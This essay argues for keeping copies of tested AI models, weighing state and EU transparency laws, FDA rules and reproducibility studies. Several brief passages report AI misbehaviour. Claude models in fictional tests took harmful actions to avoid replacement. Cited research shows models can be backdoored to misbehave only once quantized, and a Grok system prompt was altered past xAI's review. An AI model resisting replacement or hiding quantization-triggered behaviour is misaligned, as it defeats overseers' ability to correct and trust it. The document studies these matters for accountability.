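Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make through a separate amendment. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. These dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the original was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendment addressed this by aligning the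 law with California's.

The amendment, Senate bill S8828, replaced the entire article and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, March 19 by a plain count, so its replication clause may have been in force for about a week. The new article omits the clause, probably because the California law it was modeled on has none.

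### What the amended law keeps

The version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that takes effect in January requires large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card, the kind of safety report OpenAI published for o3, can serve as the transparency report.

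Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. The text does not state when the five years begin.

This duty covers only what a developer redacts from a published document. A developer that blacks out a test score in its report must keep the score. If it instead publishes a two-paragraph summary and redacts nothing, the clause doesn't require it to keep anything, even the logs, prompts and software behind the summary.

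The law mentions unreleased model weights only to require that a developer's framework describe how the developer secures them against unauthorised modification or transfer. A developer could meet that requirement for an old checkpoint by deleting it.

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may adopt rules to implement the law. The office may also consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers send in their frameworks. This authority is a doubtful basis for requiring developers to keep reserve copies, because storing a model is neither reporting nor publication, although Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* both describe the authority as broad. A rule that made developers report which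 checkpoint they had tested, perhaps with its hash, would fit the wording much better. The office can also recommend changes to the law in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028.

The office is still new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

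### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the same retention rule. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries can cover models the public has never used, but the state does not receive the underlying tests or the models. Morrison Foerster treats the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical.

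Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with this kind of AI safety law and the first of the three to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits, which begin in 2028, as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

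Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and related matters, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The law also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so an auditor might well check whether the promised safety tests took place. But the auditor could do all of this from documents and interviews, without running a model.

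The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, which might include a tested checkpoint if the developer still has it. The law doesn't require the developer to keep it, and an annual audit could come many months after the test. The developer may also prevent the auditor from copying, retaining or removing materials, and may require the review to take place on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but they leave the evidence with the company being audited, which the drug rule avoids.

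In Illinois, the developer must keep the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. New York's 2025 text set the same period for test records. The Illinois report contains the auditor's conclusions and describes the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, but someone inspecting it later might not be able to see the underlying evidence.

SB 315 also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format would help someone compare claims across many models, but would do little to help them check whether a given claim was true.

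### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators a stronger power of inspection. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to maintain technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. Documentation for models that pose systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, must describe evaluation methods in more detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, commits signatories to keep documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. Meta declined to sign the code when it was published.

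Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the documents do not settle whether the provider has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request source code and access through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

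None of the three American laws expressly gives a regulator the right to test a model. The European Commission's power to test models would be most useful for a model still in service, since the Commission could compare its own results with the provider's documents. The power is less useful in a dispute about a past test, because neither the Act nor the code expressly requires a provider to keep each tested checkpoint. The Commission could ask for access to a snapshot and learn that the provider had deleted it during ordinary development.

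### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

The clearest commitment to keep models themselves is voluntary. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. (Deprecation is the process of phasing out a model before retiring it.)

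Anthropic gave four reasons for trying to reduce the harm of retiring models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement, so treating retirement as less final might make such behaviour less likely. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. The last reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

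The research reason is closest to the purpose of a reserve copy, because a model kept for study could also help someone check an old result. But the commitment does not provide for audits or give outsiders a right to examine what is stored, and Anthropic is the only custodian. The commitment covers weights and a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. It does not mention the system prompts, scaffolds, safeguards or serving stacks from earlier tests.

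A larger problem is that the promise may not cover every tested model. It covers the weights of the released Claude Opus 4.5. It covers Opus 4.5 Preview, the snapshot that the UK AI Security Institute tested for sabotage, only if that snapshot was also in significant internal use, a phrase Anthropic does not define. Anthropic may have kept the snapshot anyway, as companies often keep old checkpoints for their own research, but the promise does not require it to.

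If a company deliberately released a different model from the one tested, a promise to preserve released models would also fail to save the tested one. Anthropic has in effect adopted a generous version of the batch-sample rule.

Claude Opus 3 is an example of how a released model can stay in use after it is retired. Anthropic retired the model, which dates from March 2024, on January 5, 2026. It was the first to go through the full retirement process under Anthropic's model deprecation commitments. Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying subscribers could keep using the model and that others could request access through the API. It also gave the model a newsletter, after Opus 3 expressed interest during a retirement interview in sharing its reflections.

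A researcher who doubts a published finding about Opus 3 can therefore still query the model, which is more than most preservation policies would need to offer. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character compelling, and it did not promise the same for every later model. It said the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is far cheaper, and Anthropic called that part of the commitment a small, low-cost step.

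When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can keep them, which creates an archive even if the developer never promised one. Meta published the weights of the standard version of Llama 4 Maverick but not the experimental one, so nobody can use the public copies to establish what earned the LMArena score. Open release, like Anthropic's commitment, preserves the version the public received, which may not be the version that was tested.

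### Enforcement when nobody approves the model

FDA can refuse approval when an applicant withholds reserve samples. The American AI laws give regulators no similar power over a developer whose tested checkpoint is later found to be missing. A developer in California, New York or Illinois publishes its transparency report before or at release, and no official has to accept the results first.

New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This is closer to registering a business than to licensing a product. New York's office can ask for further information in the statement, which might give it a limited way to find out what developers keep. It has no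 express power to reject a statement because it finds the safety evidence weak.

The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 had no approval step either, but it barred a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban, provides only for money penalties, and lowers the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois uses the same lower figures, and Morrison Foerster gives California's cap as $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

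Even these penalties may not apply to lost records. New York's penalty clause lists failures to publish or transmit documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. Illinois's clause adds failure to have an audit. Neither clause includes failure to retain information.

The item about frameworks could give a developer's voluntary promise to keep checkpoints some legal force. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would keep every checkpoint behind a published safety result, deleting one could become a violation that carries a penalty. The developer could still withdraw the promise for future models if it published the change and its justification within 30 days.

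Without such a promise, a missing model mainly hurts the state, whereas a drug sponsor can lose its study if samples are missing. The model's published safety result stands until someone proves it wrong, and the best evidence against it may be gone.

### Proving that a safety statement was false

All three states ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A reserve copy could be valuable evidence of whether a statement was true and whether it was reasonable.

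Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons, based on tests of a checkpoint from a month before release. An incident after release then suggests the claim was wrong. With the stored configuration, investigators could repeat the original tests and then run them on the released model.

If the stored checkpoint performed as reported and the released model proved more dangerous, the developer would have reported the test accurately but made an inaccurate claim about the released model. The case would depend on whether the developer had good reason to think the two were alike and what it had done to check. If the stored checkpoint also gave dangerous help, investigators would ask whether the developer had misreported the test or run it badly. If both models behaved as the report described, the developer would have a strong defence, which is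 one reason a careful company might want to keep the copy voluntarily.

The amended New York law makes this evidence more useful in one respect. The 2025 text prohibited "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions, so a case would have depended heavily on what people at the company knew. Under the new wording, a sincere statement can still be a violation if it was unreasonable. A large, easily measured difference between the tested and released models would help show that a statement was unreasonable, but investigators would still need emails, test logs and witnesses to establish what the developer had relied on.

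The bans concern only catastrophic risk, which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading score on a test of whether a model can help with a major cyberattack might break them. Meta would not have broken them by entering a different version of Maverick in LMArena, because its score there was a claim about popularity.

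Some cases would probably begin with an employee's report. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers or violations, but Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. If the allegation resembled LeCun's about Llama 4, investigators could examine stored copies instead of weighing one person's memory against another's.

A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and deleting a checkpoint at that stage could bring separate penalties. But the company may have deleted the checkpoint long before then. Developers produce many checkpoints in the weeks before a release, and they may not see a reason to keep a particular one until the public version behaves in a way the safety report did not predict.

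## What would have to be kept, and for which tests?

A reserve copy would need to hold the whole tested configuration, including the weights and scaffold, along with the test questions, the grading method and the logs. The most workable rule would require a copy for each checkpoint whose results support a release decision or a published safety claim, plus a copy of the released model for comparison. Developers can't store everything a test uses, because some items, such as a live website or another company's model, are outside their control. Each copy would therefore also need a manifest that lists every item and marks the missing ones.

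### Same weights, different behaviour

A model's weights need software to load them and feed them text. A tokenizer splits the text into fragments called tokens and gives each a number. A chat template adds markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's answers. If either changes, the same conversation gives the weights different input. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on a popular serving program, advises users to get a copy of the model with updated chat templates so that it calls tools properly.

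Numerical precision also matters. Companies often quantize models to save memory, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model asked to make a decision as of a past date draws on knowledge of later events. With the same weights, one measure of this effect was 19.3 percentage points at 8 bits, 17.2 at 4 bits and 5.6 at 16 bits, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

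The effect of quantization on safety behaviour is harder to predict. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the medical model Meditron-7B refused 10.2 percent of harmful requests at 16 bits and 7.3 percent at 4 bits. Refusal rates varied much more between the five models tested, from 10.2 to 74.9 percent at 16 bits. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier audits had conflicting results even on the direction of the effect. It also cites work showing that an attacker can make a model behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so a 16-bit archive of such a model would look safe.

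The reserve copy should contain the converted file that the evaluators used, because the original weights and the conversion recipe may not be enough to reproduce it. None of the 198 quantized files examined in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recorded the environment that produced it. Repeating a conversion with the same program on the same machine gave an identical file every time, but a different type of computer could produce a different file from the same recipe.

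Even an identical file can behave differently in another serving program. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) points out that programs may round numbers in a different order or store intermediate results at a different precision. A more ordinary cause is a difference in sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and top-p, which excludes the least likely ones. Moonshot found that its openly published models scored differently on outside hosts, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of these cases to wrong sampling settings.

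Without a record of the configuration, outsiders can detect such differences but struggle to explain them. *DiFR* (2025) compared five companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a reference copy. Three diverged noticeably more than the others, possibly because of heavy quantization or merely a different tokenizer or chat template.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to infrastructure, so testing a stored copy of the weights would not have revealed them.

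One was a routing error that, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

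The other two faults affected how the servers chose tokens. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a detailed summary of Anthropic's account, explains that misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The remaining fault involved a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and they could rank different tokens as most likely. Sometimes the servers excluded the most likely token. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

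The routing error affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent through Google's. Two groups evaluating "Claude Sonnet 4" on the same afternoon could have been testing differently configured systems.

Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults may therefore have had little effect on average scores, but they could still affect a safety test that looks for rare failures. Outside evaluators couldn't have allowed for the problem at the time, since Anthropic was still adding an affected model to its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12. To find out later which answers to discard, an evaluator would need logs showing which server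 and software version had produced each one.

### System prompts, default settings and filters

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the xAI chatbot that replies to users on X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI has since published Grok's system prompts.

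The Grok change was conspicuous, but a prompt can also do damage that careful testing misses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming agent, Claude Code, worse in spring 2026. One was a system-prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3 percent lower on one of them. It removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

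Anthropic had also lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and a bug had made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. None of this affected the API, so someone testing the same models there would have seen no change. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug because they were running an internal experiment and a display change that hid it. The company promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. A reserve copy has to include default settings that the evaluators never chose or noticed.

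The copy should also include the safety filters. Many are models themselves, with their own weights and a threshold for blocking a request. If the evaluators switched the filters off, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its July 2026 cyber tests, the manifest must record that.

### Scaffolds, questions and logs

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a scaffold alone can change a safety score. Six models answered questions on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and when to refuse, both directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. When the models answered directly, 75.9 percent of their answers were safe. The share was 75.1 percent with a scaffold that let the model reason and use simple tools, and 75.0 percent with one that had a second copy of the model criticise the first. With the third scaffold, called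 map-reduce, it was only 68.6 percent.

Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate call to the model, and combines the results. The splitting usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the calls received a different question from the one in the test. The effect also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

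Scaffolds explained far less of the variation in results than the choice of benchmark did. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also needed different scoring methods. The copy should therefore include the questions exactly as the model received them.

Scaffolds may matter more for tests of ability. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of them across nine scaffolds, a range of almost 30 percentage points. Different teams built these systems, so part of the gap may come from other differences in their work. Recording a scaffold's name isn't enough, because three entries that paired the same model with the same named scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.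 Only 46 percent of all entries had a single usable label for the model.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that how much the scaffold affects results varies greatly between benchmarks. It recommends either testing a model in several scaffolds or treating the model and its scaffold together as the thing being tested. A reserve copy suits the second approach because it preserves a particular combination of model and scaffold.

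Good logs can show that evaluators tested the wrong thing. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and another 66 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question. Neither mistake would have been visible in a file with only final scores.

### Grading models and comparison models

The drug rule covers the reference standard as well as the test article, because FDA's chemists compare the two. Manufacturers objected that large quantities of the brand-name drug from a single lot could be hard to find, but FDA kept the requirement.

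Safety evaluations rarely have an official reference product, but many depend on a second model. A developer may claim that its new model is no more dangerous than its last one, so checking that claim later would require both models. More often, the second model is a grader that judges whether each of the tested model's answers is harmful, because reading thousands of long answers by hand is slow.

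The grader's instructions can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the same grader rated between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on which of 12 prompts it received. Much of the variation came from rewording alone.

Replacing the grader can do more damage. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a newer release of a grading model is not reliably better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three models scored the same research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93 percent of the proposals an identical score, and 59 percent of the top-ranked group changed. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a casual reader might not have noticed the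 problem. Adjusting its scores to match the old average would not have restored the ranking. The failure may not occur in safety tests, which the study did not cover, and the same version could still distinguish good work from bad when reviewing code. But an inspector could not assume that the next version of a grader is an adequate substitute.

Regrading the same answers with the original grader can give very stable results. When Gringras did this with 10,870 answers, 98.3 percent of the labels matched. A different model, GPT-5.2, agreed with the original scoring on 90 percent of a smaller sample, but only moderately on the refusal questions.

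The model that originally graded a test may not be available for long. OpenAI has scheduled o3 and GPT-5 to shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Generally available models get at least six months' notice, but previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access after a shutdown. It has also scheduled its hosted service for running and grading evaluations to close on November 30, 2026, so the grading software can become unavailable too.

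Researchers already run into this problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared graders on Portuguese and English essays, but the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the two rounds, so the study has no English grades from that model. Some graders are also hard to identify. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) gives dated version names for OpenAI's models but only access dates for those from Anthropic and Google, which did not offer dated versions through their APIs at the time.

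An evaluator could keep the grading model available by choosing one with downloadable weights and storing it with everything else. If only a commercial model is good enough, the evaluator could ask the model's owner to promise continued access. At a minimum, the evaluator should save every answer in full, with its grade and the grader's instructions, so that people or another model can grade the answers again.

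FDA doesn't require a site to keep samples of a reference solution that it mixes for the study, because someone can mix it again. A similar exception would be useful for AI. A developer wouldn't have to store a running server if it kept the files and exact instructions for setting up another. The exception wouldn't cover a commercial grader, since outsiders don't have instructions for making one.

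### Which tests should the rule cover?

The 1990 interim rule was unclear about which studies it covered. One section applied to studies "required for approval", while another also covered those "submitted in support of" approval. Several companies asked whether they had to keep drugs from all of their many studies that involved taking blood samples. In 1993 FDA deleted the broader phrase, limiting the rule to studies required for approval. Under its 2024 draft guidance, sites also need not keep samples from studies that test only whether a patch irritates the skin or sticks to it, or from laboratory studies that describe a product without testing bioequivalence.

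In the American states that have passed AI safety laws, no official approves models, so a retention rule needs another way to identify the tests that matter. The rule could require developers to keep every checkpoint they test, only the checkpoints whose test results they rely on, or only the released model.

Requiring developers to keep every tested checkpoint would preserve the most evidence, but developers run automated tests throughout training, and most of the results never support any public claim. The rule would also give developers a reason to test less often, and it could still miss the released model if they kept training after the last test.

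Keeping only the released model, the equivalent of a batch sample, would be simple and would help with later complaints. But it would not have preserved what the evaluators tested in the cases of Llama 4 Maverick, the o3 preview and the Opus 4.5 snapshot.

The rule closest to FDA's would cover results that support a release decision or a published safety claim. It would include outside evaluators' tests when the developer cites them. If the developer publishes an average across several checkpoints, as OpenAI did for o3's image tests, it would have to keep all of those checkpoints. A developer could still test whether five checkpoints help with biological weapons, publish the most reassuring result and delete the other four checkpoints. To discourage this, the rule could require a log of every run of an evaluation that the developer later cites, with the checkpoint, date and score. Anyone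 reading the log would see the four unpublished results, but couldn't repeat those tests without the deleted checkpoints.

A developer may not know during a test whether it will rely on the result when deciding on release. It could keep every formally tested checkpoint until it makes that decision, then delete those whose results it did not use. FDA's draft guidance recommends that drug companies include their plans for reserve samples in the study protocol, including who will select the samples and how. AI developers could similarly list in advance the evaluations that will count towards release.

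### A manifest for an invented evaluation

Suppose a developer tests its new model, Heron 3, on 40 hacking tasks, with 10 attempts at each. In 30 of the tasks, the model attacks a simulated company network, and a script checks whether it has obtained a hidden file. In the other 10, it writes a plan of attack after consulting a public website that lists software flaws, and another company's model grades the plan. The developer then announces that Heron 3 is no better at hacking than Heron 2. The manifest might look like this:

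| Item | Version recorded | Can the developer keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 3 weights | Checkpoint 41, the 8-bit file used in the test | Stored |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Files supplied with checkpoint 41 | Stored |
| Serving software | Build 2.8, with its compiler and libraries | Stored |
| Chips | Model, number and driver version | Only described |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort | Stored |
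| System prompt | Revision 17 | Stored |
| Safety filter | Version 6, switched off for all 400 attempts | Stored |
| Scaffold and tools | Release 3.2, with all code and permissions | Stored |
| Simulated network | Disk images from the first day of testing | Stored |
| Tasks and scoring script | Set B, revision 4 | Stored, with restricted access |
| Website of software flaws | Address and times of access | Site not kept; pages the model opened stored |
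| Outside grading model | Name and access dates; no dated version available | Not kept; grading instructions stored |
| Heron 2, for comparison | Released weights and its own test settings | Stored |
| Logs | All 400 attempts by each model, with grades and server records | Stored |

For the 30 network tasks, an inspector would have everything except the original chips. The 10 written tasks are weaker evidence. The inspector could have experts grade the saved plans again, but might not be able to find out why the original grader scored them as it did. In a rerun, Heron 3 might also look for a web page that it didn't open the first time and that has since changed or been removed.

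The developer could have avoided both problems by giving the model a stored copy of the website and choosing a grader with downloadable weights. FDA expects similar planning from drug companies. When one commenter asked for smaller reserves of expensive or scarce products, the agency refused and told applicants to allow for the reserve when deciding how much to make.

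## Could a stored model reproduce a safety result?

A stored model can usually reproduce a result that is a rate, such as the share of answers that were harmful, if the inspector can run the test enough times. Getting the same answers word for word is harder, and is realistic only if the evaluators planned for it when they ran the original test. Nobody can exactly repeat a test in which the model used the live internet. But inspectors can also give a stored model tests that did not exist when its developer released it, and these may reveal more than repeating the original test would.

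Reproducing the model's outputs word for word would confirm that the inspector has the right weights, software and settings, much as FDA's chemists confirm a drug's identity without repeating the study. Measuring the rate again would check the published finding. New tests could reveal dangers that the original evaluators missed.

### Why identical models give different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At any temperature above zero, it picks partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt soon diverge. The random choices come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and an inspector who knows the seed can reproduce them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the answer never changes.

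In practice, a stored model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's user forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The discrepancies inside a language model are normally tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can change too.

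Horace He and colleagues argued in a September 10, 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that a model's output rarely varies between runs because a chip's parallel processors finish in a different order. Engineers had commonly blamed this, but the calculations for a token usually contain no step in which the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first.

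Willison (2025) quotes the post's alternative explanation, that the load on the server varies. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt may therefore go through a slightly different calculation at noon, when the server is busy, than at midnight. An evaluator who shares a server with paying customers cannot control the batch size and normally has no record of it.

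### Deterministic inference

Horace He and colleagues sent one prompt to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, according to Suiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. The team then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

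*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the new kernels caused a slowdown of about 61.5 percent, which the team behind SGLang, a widely used serving program, later reduced to about 34 percent. At those rates, an evaluation that normally takes 10 hours would take about 16 hours with the first version and a little over 13 with the second.

A developer could easily accept that delay for an important safety test, but would be reluctant to impose it on customers. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 percent fall in a server's output when a single request in a batch needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why companies mostly confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification. Its method lets the server use the fast kernels, checks the result, and redoes the work only where the answer differs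 from the reproducible one.

Other projects avoid special kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape, because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for the runs being compared. The other requests in the batch can change, but the method doesn't guarantee the same answer at a different batch size. An evaluator who used it would have to store the batch layout with the other settings.

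According to *Vosti* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and DeepSeek's software all had deterministic modes by September 2026. *Vosti* also proves mathematically that, under stated assumptions, its own serving program always gives the same result for the same request. It cites measurements of how results vary between types of chip and between ways of dividing a model across several chips, so an inspector with the right files might still get different text on different chips.

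Evaluators have to switch on the deterministic mode before the original test. If they used an ordinary server, the model's answers depended on batches that nobody recorded, and a deterministic rerun might not match the logs. If the developer uses the mode only for testing, the serving stack in the test also differs from the one the public gets. The effect on average behaviour is probably small, but someone would need to check.

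Repeating a test exactly also gives limited evidence about safety. If a deterministic system gave 3 harmful answers in 200 runs, the same prompts and seeds will produce the same 3 however often the inspector repeats them. That would be strong evidence that the developer reported the test accurately. To learn more about how often the model gives harmful answers, the inspector needs new seeds or new prompts.

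### How many runs a retest needs

Suppose the original evaluators ran a model 200 times and counted 3 harmful answers, or 1.5 percent. An inspector then runs the stored copy another 200 times with new seeds and counts 9, or 4.5 percent. The tripled rate looks bad for the developer.

The usual way to judge the difference is to ask how often chance alone would produce one this large. If the true rate was the same both times, the best estimate of it comes from combining the runs, and the standard error measures how much the difference between two such sets typically varies:

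Combined rate = (3 + 9) / (200 + 200) = 0.03

Standard error = √[0.03 × 0.97 × (1/200 + 1/200)] ≈ 0.0171

z = (0.045 − 0.015) / 0.0171 ≈ 1.8

This difference falls short of the conventional 5 percent significance level, which requires a z of at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time. The formula is only approximate for counts this small, and Fisher's exact test, which suits them better, gives 14 percent.

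On this evidence, the inspector could neither accuse the developer of misreporting nor announce that the result had held up. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 6.3, so the true rate may be unchanged or several times higher. If other evidence shows that the stored configuration is the original one, it makes sense to combine the 400 runs. The best estimate is then 3 percent, twice the published figure, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 5.2 percent.

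More runs would help, but the number rises quickly when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether the released model is twice as likely as the tested one to give a harmful answer, at 3 percent against 1.5 percent. A common standard is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The calculation uses 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power:

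Runs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.015)² ≈ 1,530

The inspector would need about 1,530 runs of each version, or 3,060 total. This is a strong reason to keep the model as well as the published score. Without the stored copy, the inspector could run the released version thousands of times but would have only the original 200 runs of the tested version. A model with a true rate of 3 percent would produce 3 or fewer harmful answers in 200 runs about 15 percent of the time, so those runs can't reliably distinguish the two rates.

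An inspector who wants to confirm a result rather than find fault with it needs a different test, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In bioequivalence studies, FDA requires the sponsor to show that the whole confidence interval lies inside a permitted band. An AI inspector could do the same, deciding in advance that, say, a change of less than one percentage point is unimportant. If the true rate was 1.5 percent both times, the inspector would need about 2,530 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance that a 90 percent confidence interval would fit inside that band.

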